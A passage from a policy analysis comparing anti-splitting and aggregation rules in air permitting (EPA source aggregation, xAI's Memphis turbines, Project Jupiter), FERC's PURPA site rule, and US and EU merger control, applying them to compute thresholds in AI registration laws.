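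NTAA's *Draft Guidance Interpreting Adjacent Fact Sheet* (2018), from an association of tribal air-quality officials, criticised the draft memorandum. The association expected companies to deliberately structure projects as two minor sources instead of one major source. The memorandum simplifies decisions by removing one subject of argument. But it leaves a company with sites two miles apart almost as uncertain as before because, unlike the federal rules for small power plants, it sets no fixed distance bands.

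### Meadowbrook and the meaning of control

Even neighbouring facilities count separately if different people control them. In a letter to Pennsylvania's environmental regulator, EPA (2018) considered a plant that Meadowbrook Energy planned to build next to the Keystone landfill. The plant would take gas from the landfill, process it and sell it as fuel. The two properties touched and shared an industry code, but neither company owned any part of the other.

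EPA had broadened its understanding of control. In 1980 it said it would be guided by a definition from securities law, the power to direct a company's management and policies. Later its officials weighed a long list of factors, such as whether two businesses shared staff, managers or equipment, and whether one depended on the other. In some cases they found common control based on dependence alone, for example where one company had promised to buy all of another's output and so could influence how much the other produced.

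Under this approach, officials could have decided the Meadowbrook case either way. The landfill expected to send all its gas to Meadowbrook, which suggested dependence. But the landfill also had enough flares to burn the gas itself, and Meadowbrook was looking for other suppliers.

EPA used the case to narrow the meaning of control. One company now controls another only if it can dictate the other's decisions, not just influence them, and leave it no real choice. That power can come from a contract or from shares. EPA also considers only decisions that affect whether air permit requirements apply or whether a company complies with them, such as whether to build a new boiler or install a filter. Providing the security guards for both sites doesn't count.

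By this standard, the two companies were separate. Meadowbrook could refuse the landfill's gas, but it did not control the flares that would then burn it, so it could not determine whether the landfill obeyed the law. The landfill could not force Meadowbrook to take its gas or tell it how to run its equipment. EPA left the final decision to Pennsylvania.

The main argument for the narrower reading is fairness. If two companies form one source, an official at one may have to certify the other's compliance without access to its equipment. A broad test of control can also help polluters. EPA noted that companies sometimes want regulators to combine their facilities, because a reduction in emissions at one can then offset an increase at another.

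The argument against the new approach is that independent companies can cooperate closely and still count as separate sources. Mondaq's *EPA Modifies Source Determination Test* (2018) observed that the decision cleared the way for the plant and the landfill to avoid being regulated as one source. EPA anticipated some abuse and warned in a footnote to its letter that it would not be appropriate to evade the rules by using the approach to "artificially separate a source into multiple sources". But the footnote doesn't explain how to tell an artificial separation from an ordinary commercial one.

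The affiliate wording in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act follows the same securities definition. EPA began with that definition, but its readings of control have ranged from influence over production to the power to dictate specific decisions. A court deciding whether a developer controls its joint venture could face the same range of readings.

### Projects divided over time

A company can also divide an expansion into stages. New Source Review covers a change at an existing major source only if it increases emissions by a significant amount, which for nitrogen oxides is 40 tons a year. Two changes that each add 30 tons would both avoid review if officials considered them separately.

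EPA prevents this by adding together projects that are "substantially related". Projects are substantially related if they have a clear technical or economic connection, or if one would lose much of its benefit without the other. Timing alone is not enough to connect them. According to an article on JD Supra, EPA published this interpretation in January 2009, reconsidered it for nearly a decade and decided in November 2018 to keep it.

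Suppose a paper mill installs a larger boiler this year and, next year, a paper machine that the old boiler could not have powered. The projects are related, so the mill needs a permit for their combined emissions of 60 tons. If the mill also replaces its office heating this year, that project probably counts separately.

Once a change has been in operation for three years, officials may presume that it is not substantially related to a later one. Evidence to the contrary, such as a plan showing that the mill designed both stages together from the start, could rebut this presumption.

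This rule handles a sequence of training jobs better than the banks' daily sum does. When each job continues training the model that the last one left unfinished, the technical connection is obvious, and three years is far longer than a typical training run. But the rule only works if an official knows what each job produced. That is harder than inspecting the paper mill's boiler, because a half-trained model is a file that one site can send to another.

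### AI data centres with their own power plants

Many developers now build power plants beside their data centres instead of waiting for a grid connection. Data centres usually have backup generators too. If the data centre and the power plant count as one source, their emissions are added together and may cross the threshold, according to Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*.

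EPA's page for data centre developers, last updated in October 2026, directs them to the Meadowbrook letter, to a second letter from 2018 about common control, and to the 2019 memorandum on adjacency. EPA presents the page as a way to make permitting faster and more transparent. The law firm Gibson Dunn tells its clients in *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* that the material explains, among other things, how to keep nearby sites' emissions from being counted together.

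A common arrangement is a gas plant that sells all its electricity to a separately owned data centre next door. The two have different industry codes, but EPA gives a "support facility" the code of the business it mainly serves. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, argues in its *Letter to EPA on Acid Rain Program and Islanded Power Generation Facilities* that such a plant is a support facility. If so, the two facilities meet the industry condition. They are also plainly adjacent, which leaves control as the remaining obstacle to counting them as one source. Under the Meadowbrook letter, a plant can depend on a single customer for all its income without being under that customer's control, unless the contract lets the customer direct how the turbines run.

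A dispute in New Mexico involved Project Jupiter, a data centre campus that OpenAI and Oracle are to use. The project originally sought permits for two gas-fired plants to power the campus. KANW (2025), a public radio station, reported that one would emit up to 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and the other 248.9. Each figure is just below the 250-ton threshold, but together they come to almost 499 tons.

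Colin Cox, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, accused the developers of splitting one project to avoid regulation. He said they considered the plants separate because the land between them was not continuous, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *Gas-Fired Microgrid for Project Jupiter Data Center Campus Draws Ire of Environmentalists*. Cox objected that a small strip of land should make no difference when the same owner runs both plants. If he was right about the ownership, he had a good argument even under EPA's 2019 memorandum, under which properties can be adjacent without touching.

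Oracle supported the applications. Pitcock (2026) wrote for the company in *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico* that the plants would power the campus independently of the local grid, so residents' bills would not rise. In April 2026 the developers dropped the gas turbines and diesel generators and proposed a single fuel-cell plant. Bowling (2026) reported in *NM Project Jupiter data center developers announce new plans for generating power* that the developers said this would protect local air quality.

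The new plant would have 2,275 exhaust stacks but emit less than 250 tons of each regulated pollutant. Kuhn (2026) treated all the stacks as one source in *Statement of Basis*, a draft analysis for the state regulator. She left open whether to add the data centre, which has a different owner and, for now, no emissions. The developers argued that the question was irrelevant because the fuel cells would also supply the backup power, so the data centre would need no generators. If that holds, including the data centre would not change the total. The dispute over splitting ended because the developers chose a cleaner technology, without settling whether the two original plants were one source.

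### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

In the best-known dispute over power for AI, xAI ran as many as 35 gas turbines at its data centre in South Memphis, Tennessee, and did not apply for permits until six months after it began, according to *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025). In its *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024), the Memphis coalition told the county health department that xAI seemed to be relying on an exemption for "nonroad engines", which the Act does not treat as stationary sources. Local regulators granted a permit in July 2025.

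xAI then installed 27 turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre in Memphis. The turbines stood on tractor-trailers and had no air permits. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP (2026) sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech, alleging that the turbines could together emit over 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is an average of about 63 tons each. A typical turbine would be below both the 100-ton and the 250-ton thresholds on its own, so the case for a major-source permit depends on adding them up.

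xAI's turbines should be easy to count as one source, because they are on one site, do the same job and serve one company. The parties disagree about whether trailer-mounted turbines count at all. Mississippi's regulators maintained that such turbines need no permit in their first year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. The plaintiffs say xAI needed permits before it built or ran the turbines.

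EPA revised its turbine standards in January 2026. In *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, SELC, an environmental law group opposing the company, interprets the revision as confirming that even portable turbines need permits. But Jaricus Whitlock, who heads the Mississippi regulator's air division, told the Memphis Flyer that his agency had seen no such requirement in the new rule. In May, Frantz Ward's *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as "Mobile Sources"* (2026) reported that EPA was considering classifying some truck-mounted turbines as mobile sources. That would exempt them from New Source Review and make it easier to power a data centre during construction and early operation.

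Mississippi issued a permit in March 2026 for 41 permanent turbines at the site, but the lawsuit over the original 27 continued. The US Justice Department tried to have it dismissed on constitutional grounds, and Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October (Jones, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, 2026). On 30 October she rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, finding that the turbines are "not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved air rules (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). She has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

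An exemption for mobile or temporary equipment matters so much because it applies before emissions are added up. If each of 27 turbines is exempt, their counted total is zero. EPA's January rule created a category of "temporary" turbines, used for less than 24 months, with lighter emission standards. The law firm Clark Hill notes that a company cannot replace one temporary turbine with another to get around the permit requirements. A compute law would need even more care with such an exemption. The three sites in the running example could perform 10^26 operations in about 16 days, so a developer could rent them, finish a very large run and leave well within a 24-month limit.

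### The three sites as one source

If the registration law in the three-site example copied EPA's three conditions, with AI chips in place of polluting equipment, the sites would meet the industry condition because all three are data centres. Whether they met the other two conditions would depend on which of EPA's readings the law adopted.

| Condition | Sites A and B | Sites A and C |
|---|---|---|
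| Adjacent, looking at distance alone | Uncertain at 3 km | No |
| Adjacent, with weight on how the sites work together | Probably | Almost certainly not |
| Within a quarter of a mile and sharing equipment | No | No |
| Common control, as power to dictate relevant decisions | Depends on the joint venture's agreement | Probably not |
| Common control, including influence and dependence | Probably | Possibly |

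Site B is 3 km (about 1.9 miles) from Site A. In 1980 EPA treated two facilities almost the same distance apart as one source because a pipeline connected them and neither made products independently. The private fibre between A and B is similar to that pipeline, since each site contributes to a model that neither would finish alone. Under the 2019 memorandum, an official would ignore the fibre and decide whether 3 km counts as nearby, and two officials could reasonably disagree about that.

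An official following the Meadowbrook letter would decide who controls Site B by asking who makes the decisions that determine whether the registration duty applies. The developer's 45% stake in the joint venture does not settle that. For a capacity threshold, the key decision is how many chips to install. If the joint venture's agreement lets the developer decide that, the developer controls the site for this purpose. If the other partners can outvote it, the developer has only influence, even as the site's sole customer. If both conditions are met, A and B form one cluster above the threshold, which must be registered.

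At Site C, the cloud company decides how many chips to install and the developer decides what they run. The developer therefore controls the decision that matters for a threshold on total operations, but not the one that matters for a capacity threshold. This distinction makes no difference under EPA's conditions, because all of them must be met and Site C, at 900 km, is too far away. Even the most generous of the letters in the *Summit* opinion concerned sites no more than 40 miles apart.

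An adjacency condition makes more sense for air pollution than for computing. Neighbouring plants pollute the same local air, while plants 900 km apart mostly do not, so little is lost by counting distant plants separately. A model is just as capable if a third of the chips that trained it were in another region. Under an adjacency condition, a developer could keep Site B out of the total by building it 50 km away instead of 3 km. This would require a longer fibre link but have almost no effect on the training run.

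## Small power plants: a distance rule with a middle zone

EPA never set a general distance at which two properties stop being adjacent. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity sales in the United States, set a fixed distance for small renewable power plants in 1980. Some developers built just beyond it, so in 2020 FERC replaced it with two distances, and the result for plants between them depends on evidence.

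### Favourable terms up to 80 megawatts

Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act (PURPA) in 1978, partly because established utilities were reluctant to buy electricity from other producers. The Act requires utilities to buy electricity from "qualifying facilities", which include small renewable plants. Utilities normally pay their avoided cost, which is what they would otherwise have paid to generate the electricity or buy it elsewhere. Qualifying facilities are also exempt from many federal and state rules for utilities.

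A renewable plant qualifies under PURPA only if its capacity, added to that of any other facilities "located at the same site (as determined by the Commission)", is no more than 80 megawatts. A 160-megawatt solar farm therefore has no guaranteed buyer, but a developer could get one by building two 80-megawatt farms that FERC treats as separate sites. Compute thresholds create the same incentive to divide, although they impose duties above a line rather than giving benefits below one.

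Plants can certify themselves as qualifying, subject to protests and FERC's review (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The court's case concerned how to measure a plant's capacity against the 80-megawatt limit. Broadview Solar, a project in Montana, combined a 160-megawatt solar array with a 50-megawatt battery. The court agreed with FERC that only the power a plant can send to the grid counts, even if its equipment can generate more (Troutman Energy Report, *Divided Panel of the D.C. Circuit Upholds FERC's Interpretation of PURPA*, 2025). A compute law that took this approach would count what a cluster can do with its power supply and network, which may be less than the combined rating of its chips.

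### The one-mile rule

In 1980, FERC defined two plants as being at the same site if they were within a mile of each other, used the same energy resource and had the same owner. Plants more than a mile apart were at separate sites, whatever else they shared. FERC admitted that the distance was "essentially arbitrary", but thought that deciding each case on its evidence would be "burdensome and confusing".

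Landowners and electricity buyers later argued that they should be allowed to prove that two plants more than a mile apart were really one project. FERC refused in 2012. The law firm Stoel Rives' *FERC Confirms That Its "One-Mile" Rule is a Safe Harbor* calls the result a safe harbour because a developer that kept its plants more than a mile apart could be certain that they would count separately.

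That certainty made the rule easy to exploit. FERC eventually found that some large projects were splitting into smaller ones and "strategically spacing themselves slightly more than one mile apart", according to the Ninth Circuit's *SEIA v. FERC* (2023). FERC accepted that this did not happen every day but cited specific projects that had done it.

### Order 872: two fixed lines and a presumption

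FERC changed the definition in FERC's *Qualifying Facility Rates and Requirements Implementation Issues* (2020), known as Order 872, which took effect on 31 December 2020. For plants that use the same resource and have the same owner or affiliated owners, the result now depends on which of three bands they fall into:

- **One mile or less:** the plants are at the same site, and no evidence can change that.
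- **More than one mile but less than ten:** FERC presumes that the plants are at separate sites, but a challenger can prove otherwise.
- **Ten miles or more:** the plants are at separate sites, and no evidence can change that.

The regulation, eCFR's *Criteria for qualifying small power production facilities*, measures the distance between the nearest edges of the two plants' generating equipment, so a developer can't add distance by moving an office or a fence. FERC may waive this method of calculation for good cause.

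In the middle band, FERC weighs many kinds of evidence, and no single factor decides the case. Its examples fall into roughly these groups:

| Subject | Signs that two plants are one site |
|---|---|
| Land | Common ownership or leases, access routes, easements or permits |
| Equipment | Shared infrastructure, control systems, collector lines or step-up transformers |
| Grid connection | Shared connection agreements, equipment or connection points |
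| Ownership and finance | The same or affiliated owners; common debt or equity |
| Operation and sales | The same operator, energy source or buyer |
| Construction | Shared engineering or procurement contracts; the same builder within 12 months |
| Timing | Sales agreements signed, or plants put into service, within 12 months of each other |

The challenger has the burden of proof. Since Order 872, a utility or other interested party can protest a self-certification without paying a filing fee, but FERC did not give challengers a right to demand documents from the developer.

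An existing plant remains protected by the old rule until it undergoes a substantive change, such as a change in ownership of at least 10% or new equipment that increases capacity by one megawatt or 5%, whichever is greater. A 60-megawatt plant could therefore add almost three megawatts without becoming subject to the new rule.

### Three 60-megawatt plants

Suppose a developer owns two qualifying 60-megawatt solar plants, North and South, 12 miles apart. It wants to certify a third plant of the same size. Any two together exceed the 80-megawatt limit, so the third plant qualifies only if FERC counts it alone.

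| Distance from North | Distance from South | Capacity counted under the 1980 rule | Capacity counted under Order 872 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 miles | 11.2 miles | 120 MW | 120 MW |
| 1.2 miles | 10.8 miles | 60 MW | 60 MW, or 120 MW if a challenger succeeds |
| 6 miles | 6 miles | 60 MW | 60 MW, or up to 180 MW if a challenger succeeds |
| 10 miles or more | 10 miles or more | 60 MW | 60 MW |

Under the 1980 rule, the developer could secure the benefits for the third plant by moving it 0.4 miles. Under Order 872, the same move only creates a presumption in the developer's favour. To be certain of the benefits, the developer has to build the third plant at least ten miles from both other plants, or make it independent enough to survive a challenge.

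The third row also shows that the total depends on which plant is applying. The new plant is six miles from both North and South, so it could count together with both, although North and South can never count with each other. The 2023 executive order's definition of a cluster avoided this inconsistency by counting indirect links between machines.

### Dalreed Solar: a challenge that succeeded

In May 2022 FERC applied the middle zone to Dalreed Solar, a proposed 40-megawatt plant in Oregon. Its owner, Energy of Utah, planned two more solar plants of 80 megawatts each, 1.75 and 6.26 miles away. The local utility, Portland General Electric (PGE), protested that the three were a single 200-megawatt project.

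FERC agreed in its *Order Revoking Status as a Qualifying Small Power Production Facility* (2022). The plants had the same owner, operator and intended buyer, and stood on land belonging to the same farm. A single 200-megawatt request to connect to the grid covered them, and they were to share transformers and other connection equipment.

Dalreed did not dispute these facts but offered explanations for them. It had first tried to connect to another utility, PacifiCorp, whose study estimated a cost of $77 million and a wait of ten years. It had separate leases and needed separate permits because its land was in a different county from the other two plants. It also expected the three plants to have different owners by the time they opened. FERC replied that it had to judge the project as it stood, and that a county boundary was not enough to separate plants with so much else in common.

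Dalreed also asked for a waiver, arguing among other things that it had not chosen the location to get around the rule. FERC had once granted a waiver to wind farms on three ridges where the wind was strongest, but it saw nothing comparable in this part of Oregon, where the sun shines much the same everywhere. FERC rejected Dalreed's reasons for the location and so considered it unnecessary to decide what the company had intended. By contrast, the crime of structuring under the bank rules depends on purpose.

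Dalreed had certified itself at 40 megawatts in 2020, before the new rule, but cut the figure to 20 in 2021 when it divided the project to suit PacifiCorp's process. When it went back to 40 in 2022, FERC compared the new figure with the most recent one and treated the doubling as a substantive change, which exposed the plant to the protest. Dalreed could still build the plant and sell its power in other ways, and could reapply if it stopped being affiliated with the other two plants.

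According to JD Supra, the Dalreed ruling was apparently the first time FERC had used the ten-mile factors to revoke a plant's status, and Kirkland & Ellis' *FERC Order Revokes Solar Facility's QF Status* notes that FERC rarely revokes status for any reason. There seems to be no published count of how often challengers succeed, and a count would miss developers who moved or redesigned their plants because they expected a protest. Dalreed was also an easy case because the plants shared so much, so it gives little guidance on a developer that pays for separate transformers and grid connections but keeps the same owner and buyer.

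The bands apply only to affiliated plants, so FERC also needs to know who owns each plant. In February 2026 it said that project companies must file ownership information promptly to keep their qualifying status, and may have to pay refunds if they don't, according to White & Case's *FERC Modifies Post-Closing QF Ownership Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

### The challenge in the Ninth Circuit

Solar developers and environmental groups challenged Order 872 in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. They argued that a "site" is a place, so FERC could not use two plants' contracts or owners to decide whether they shared one. The court disagreed. It reasoned that a zoo and a reservoir just over a mile apart would not normally be one site, but the zoo and the reservoir in New York's Central Park are both in Central Park. The 1980 rule had also considered owners and energy sources, in addition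 to distance.

The challengers also asked why FERC drew the outer line at ten miles and not three, five or seventeen. FERC answered that ten miles did not have to be the only reasonable choice, and that plants that far apart could safely count as separate. The court compared the choice to a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which is not unlawful merely because 50 or 60 would work equally well.

The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Petitioners' Opening Brief* raises a sharper objection, that FERC designed the ten-mile rule to disqualify more plants rather than to define a site. This is partly true, because FERC changed the rule in response to what developers were doing. But a definition that developers can satisfy by moving a plant a few hundred yards does little to enforce the limit Congress set.

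The solar developers had another good argument in FERC's earlier statements. FERC had defended a clear line for forty years and had warned that a rebuttable presumption would lead to litigation. Developers had relied on that line when choosing locations. FERC now acknowledged the extra cost and uncertainty but considered it more important to stop large projects from passing as small ones. It also pointed out that many developers who had relied on the old rule had used it to divide their projects. The court accepted this explanation, noting that existing plants keep their protection until they change substantially. It also rejected the claim that the new rule was retroactive.

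All three judges upheld the site rule. Two of them relied on *Chevron*, a doctrine that told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned it in 2024, as E&E News' *DC Circuit again upholds FERC approval of Montana solar project* recounts. The site rule is probably safe without *Chevron*. The third judge upheld the rule from the text of PURPA alone, and the law firm Steptoe's *FERC's PURPA Reform Rule Survives Judicial Review Intact* predicted that the rule would survive because Congress gave FERC broad discretion.

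That discretion helps explain why FERC won its case and EPA lost *Summit Petroleum*. A statute required FERC to determine what counted as a site. FERC also put the additional factors in a new rule before applying them, whereas EPA had read its functional test into an existing regulation.

The Ninth Circuit found, by two votes to one, that FERC should have studied the environmental effects of Order 872 as a whole, but it left the order in force. In September 2025, FERC's *Docket No. RM19-15-002* (2025) announced a study in which staff called the order's effects on development speculative. Staff estimated that the order had not reduced solar development but might have reduced wind capacity by up to 6,216 megawatts by 2026, according to Steptoe's *FERC Staff's Environmental Assessment* (2025). These estimates cover the whole order, including its price changes, so they do not show how many projects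 the site rule stopped. FERC responded to the court in March 2026 (FERC, *Summaries March 2026 Commission Meeting*, 2026), and the three bands were still in the regulations in August.

### The three sites under the distance bands

If the registration law in the three-site example used FERC's distance bands, Sites A and B, which are just under two miles apart, would fall in the middle band. Site C, about 560 miles away, would count as separate regardless of the evidence.

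Before comparing A and B, an official would have to decide whether the developer's 45% stake makes the joint venture an affiliate. If it doesn't, the bands do not apply and the sites count separately. If it does, the official would presume that the sites are separate, but a challenger would have a strong case because the private fibre resembles Dalreed's shared grid connection and the developer uses the output of both sites. Evidence that one system schedules the work at both, or that the developer ordered the chips for both under one contract, would strengthen the case. If the challenge succeeded, the developer would have to register the two sites as one cluster.

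The developer could prevent such a challenge by building Site B ten miles from Site A. But wind or solar plants that share a transformer and a grid connection need power lines between them, and longer lines cost more. Wind developers may also have only a few good ridges to choose from. Closeness is therefore reasonable but imperfect evidence that two plants are parts of one project, since Dalreed planned to share a connection with a plant more than six miles away.

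Data centres joined by fibre lose much less by moving apart, because ten miles of fibre delays a signal by only about 0.08 milliseconds. Moving the outer line to 100 miles would not solve the problem, since Site C is far beyond that and still contributes a third of the computing.

The evidence FERC considers in the middle zone would be more useful in a rule for computing than the distLimits themselves, because shared controls, financing and contracts can connect two data centres at any distance. But even without an outer distance limit, FERC's rule would leave out Site C, because the cloud company that owns the site is not the developer's affiliate.

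The middle band also depends on someone being willing and able to bring a challenge. PGE had a financial reason to protest because it would have had to buy Dalreed's electricity on PURPA's terms. It also had much of the evidence, since the plants had applied to connect to its grid. A utility that supplies both A and B might know who pays the bills, but it would gain nothing by proving that the developer had to register them.

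## Merger control: tracing ownership to one parent and ignoring avoidance devices

FERC's distance bands apply only to plants with the same owner or affiliated owners, and the affiliate provisions in the California and New York AI laws also depend on control. Merger law defines control in more detail, because companies need to know before they complete a deal whether they must report it. It also has a rule for companies that structure a deal to avoid reporting it.

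### Why a buyer might divide an acquisition

Competition authorities review large acquisitions in advance because merged businesses are hard to separate. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires both sides to notify the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The two sides must then generally wait 30 days before completing the deal, according to Lewis Rice's *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026* (2026).

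The minimum size for a reportable deal rose from $126.4 million to $133.9 million on 17 February 2026, as Covington's *FTC Announces 2026 Update of Jurisdictional and Fee Thresholds* (2026) reports. Filing fees run from $35,000 to $2.46 million. At the start of 2026 the maximum penalty for a violation was $53,088 a day, according to Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February* (2026). The waiting period before a deal can close can matter more than the fee, since a seller may need its money by a certain date and the authorities may use the time to prepare a lawsuit.

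A buyer that wants a $200 million company could try to stay under the threshold by buying half this year and half next year, or by having two subsidiaries buy half each. It could also have a friendly third party hold some of the shares.

### The 50% test and the ultimate parent

Splitting a purchase between two subsidiaries doesn't help a company stay under US merger thresholds, because US law attributes both purchases to the same "person". Section 801.1 of the merger rules defines a person as an ultimate parent entity and everything it controls, directly or indirectly. The ultimate parent entity is the company or individual at the top of the chain of control.

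A shareholder controls a company if it meets either of these conditions:

- it holds at least 50% of the voting shares;
- it has a contractual right, at present, to appoint at least 50% of the directors.

A partnership usually has no voting shares, so control means a right to at least 50% of its profits, or to at least 50% of its assets on dissolution. Two partners can both have control, for example if one is entitled to half the profits and the other to three-quarters of the assets on dissolution.

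Suppose a company called Alpha sits at the top of this chain:

| Company | Direct owner and stake | Alpha's share of the value | Does Alpha control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | Alpha, 60% | 60% | Yes |
| Gamma | Beta, 50% | 30% | Yes |
| Delta | Gamma, 45% | 13.5% | Only if Gamma can appoint at least half the board |

Officials check each link in the chain of control separately and don't multiply the percentages. If Alpha controls Beta and Beta controls Gamma, then Alpha controls Gamma, even if Alpha has only a 30% interest in Gamma's value. If Gamma has 45% of Delta's votes and can name three of its six directors, Delta belongs to the same person as Alpha. If Gamma can name only two, it doesn't control Delta.

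Someone else owns the other half of Gamma and controls it too. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) gives the example of a joint venture with two 50% owners, which is part of both persons. If the venture buys another company, both owners count as buyers. That causes little trouble in merger review, where the authorities want to hear from both. In a register of computing clusters, the same rule would count the same chips in two companies' totals.

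Under the US definition, a foreign government is not an "entity", so two companies that the same foreign government controls count as separate persons. A compute law that copied this wording would not add together the compute of two AI developers owned by one foreign state. The test in EU merger law is instead whether state-owned companies have an independent power of decision.

Definitions of control can also miss whole types of business. FTC staff long treated an interest in a partnership as neither a voting share nor an asset, so a buyer could acquire 99% of a partnership without reporting it, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act* notice on partnerships and similar businesses. The rules now cover controlling interests in such businesses. A compute law that defined control only by shares would give developers a reason to form their joint ventures as partnerships.

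### Adding earlier holdings to new ones

Splitting a purchase in two does not avoid the threshold, because section 801.13 adds the shares a buyer already holds to those it is about to acquire. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) says the threshold applies to the "aggregate holdings" that result from a deal. If a buyer holds $80 million of a company's shares and wants another $60 million, the second purchase is far below the $133.9 million threshold, but it meets the size test because the buyer would then hold $140 million.

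The buyer can't avoid this by spreading the shares around its corporate group, because a person holds whatever the companies it controls hold. Holding is also based on beneficial ownership, so the holder is whoever has the benefits and risks of owning the shares. If a stockbroker's name is on the register but a customer owns the shares, only the customer holds them.

A compute law could treat chips the same way. The developer in the three-site example has 40,000 H100s at Site A and would pass 10^20 operations per second with about 10,500 more. Under a holdings rule, it would have to register before buying those chips, whether it bought them all at once or a thousand at a time. A daily total like the one banks use would miss the gradual purchases. But the holdings rule would count only chips owned by the developer or by a company it controls.

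### Rule 801.90: looking past the device

Friendly third parties are harder to deal with, because a buyer could take 49% of a company and arrange for an associate to hold the rest, keeping its own share below 50% on paper. Section 801.90 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), requires officials to disregard any transaction or device "entered into or employed for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to notify, and to apply the ordinary rules to "the substance of the transaction".

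Rule 801.90 differs from the offence of structuring in bank law, which punishes even a failed attempt. Under the rule, companies have only the filing duties they would have had without the device, and they face penalties if they failed to file. If the underlying deal was too small to report, they have broken no rule, even if their motives were suspicious.

Officials still have to establish the purpose of a deal's structure. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The FTC Explains How It Determines Whether a Transaction Is Structured*, the FTC considers whether reasons other than avoidance explain the structure. A letter from a company's lawyer on the FTC's website cites earlier staff advice that moving a company to a new ultimate parent just before a deal is suspect if the move is a sham or the parties soon reverse it.

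The FTC's premerger staff can also change their minds about a common technique. In 2003 they advised that a special dividend, a one-off payment to shareholders, could never be an avoidance device. Taking cash out of a company this way can lower its price before a sale. The staff later withdrew that advice. This flexibility makes it harder for lawyers to design around the rule, but it also means that advice a company has relied on can change.

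### Decisive influence in the European Union

The EU test of control sets no fixed percentage of ownership. The Merger Regulation defines control as "the possibility of exercising decisive influence" over a business (European Commission, 2021). Control can come from shares, contracts or any other means, including a right to use the business's assets. The holder must be able to exercise this influence, but nobody has to prove that it does.

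A minority shareholder can control a company in several ways. Under its guidance on the Regulation, the European Commission (2008) looks at attendance at past shareholders' meetings. If less than 90% of all shares are voted, a 45% holder casts a majority of the votes. Competition Policy International cites a case in which 39% was enough because the other shares were widely dispersed, and another in which 19% was enough because the holder also had rights to approve decisions and appoint managers.

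Joint ventures often have only two or three owners, all of whom attend shareholder meetings, so control depends more on vetoes than on turnout. A partner that can block the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers usually has joint control, because the other owners need its agreement. A veto over closing or selling the venture does not confer control, because the Commission regards it as ordinary protection for an investor's money.

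The EU thresholds are based on turnover. In the main test, the companies must together have worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million in the EU, unless they all do most of their EU business in the same member state. Each company's turnover includes that of its parents, subsidiaries and sister companies.

The Regulation uses a more mechanical test than decisive influence to determine which companies belong to a group for this calculation. Two companies are in the same group if one holds more than half of the other's capital or votes, appoints more than half of its board, or has the right to manage its affairs. A shareholder that appoints exactly half the board controls the company under the US test but does not meet the European condition on board appointments.

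The Regulation also excludes sales within a group, and sales between a joint venture and the companies that jointly control it. Under this method, the joint venture's income from renting Site B to the developer would not count towards the group's revenue, whereas California's SB 53 leaves open whether it counts. If the companies in a deal jointly control a venture, they divide its sales to outsiders equally among themselves, which avoids the double counting that the US definition allows.

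### Linked deals and the two-year rule

The EU has two ways to combine deals. One applies when the parties would not have made one deal without the other. To show this, the Commission looks for contracts that are conditional on each other, or for economic evidence that the deals are linked. It treats them as a single acquisition only if the same company or companies end up with control.

The other is a fixed rule for selling a business in pieces. If the same buyer and seller, or companies in their groups, complete two or more such deals within two years, the Regulation treats them as one deal made on the date of the last.

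Suppose a large buyer with business across the EU acquires three divisions from the same seller over 18 months. Each division has EU turnover of €90 million, too little to require notification on its own. Together they have €270 million, which passes the €250 million test. According to the Commission's guidance, the rule that combines their turnover exists to stop companies from splitting a sale to avoid review, but officials don't have to prove that these companies intended to avoid it. The rule applies even if the divisions are in unrelated industries.

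Two years would be long enough to cover an AI training run. The rule's weakness is that it only combines deals between the same parties. A compute law with this rule would add up five contracts between a developer and one cloud company, but not five contracts with five cloud companies. This gap matters more for compute than for mergers, because a developer can change suppliers more easily than the buyer of a particular factory can find another seller.

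### Canon's purchase of Toshiba Medical Systems

In July 2015, an investigation found that the Japanese company Toshiba had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Toshiba decided to sell its medical-imaging subsidiary, Toshiba Medical Systems, and needed to record the proceeds by the end of its financial year on 31 March 2016. By early March it was negotiating with Canon, and too little time was left to get approval from competition authorities.

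The two companies therefore used an interim buyer. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation* (2019) sets out the sequence:

| Date in 2016 | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 March | Lawyers form MS Holding, with capital of about $300 and three shareholders whom Canon and Toshiba have vetted |
| 15 March | Toshiba divides ownership of the subsidiary into 20 voting shares, one non-voting share and 100 options to acquire nearly 135 million ordinary shares |
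| 17 March | MS Holding buys the 20 voting shares for about $900; Canon buys the non-voting share and the options for about $6.1 billion |
| 26 April | Canon and MS Holding notify the US authorities of Canon's plan to use the options |
| 19 December | With approvals in hand, Canon uses the options, at a total price of about one dollar |
| 21 December | The subsidiary buys back MS Holding's shares at a fixed price |

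After 17 March, MS Holding had 20 of the 21 issued shares, the 95% stake reported in Shearman & Sterling's *General Court Judgment in Canon a Victory for Commission Gun Jumping Enforcement* (2022). Canon had the other share, which carried no vote, so a count of voting shares would have shown that MS Holding controlled the business.

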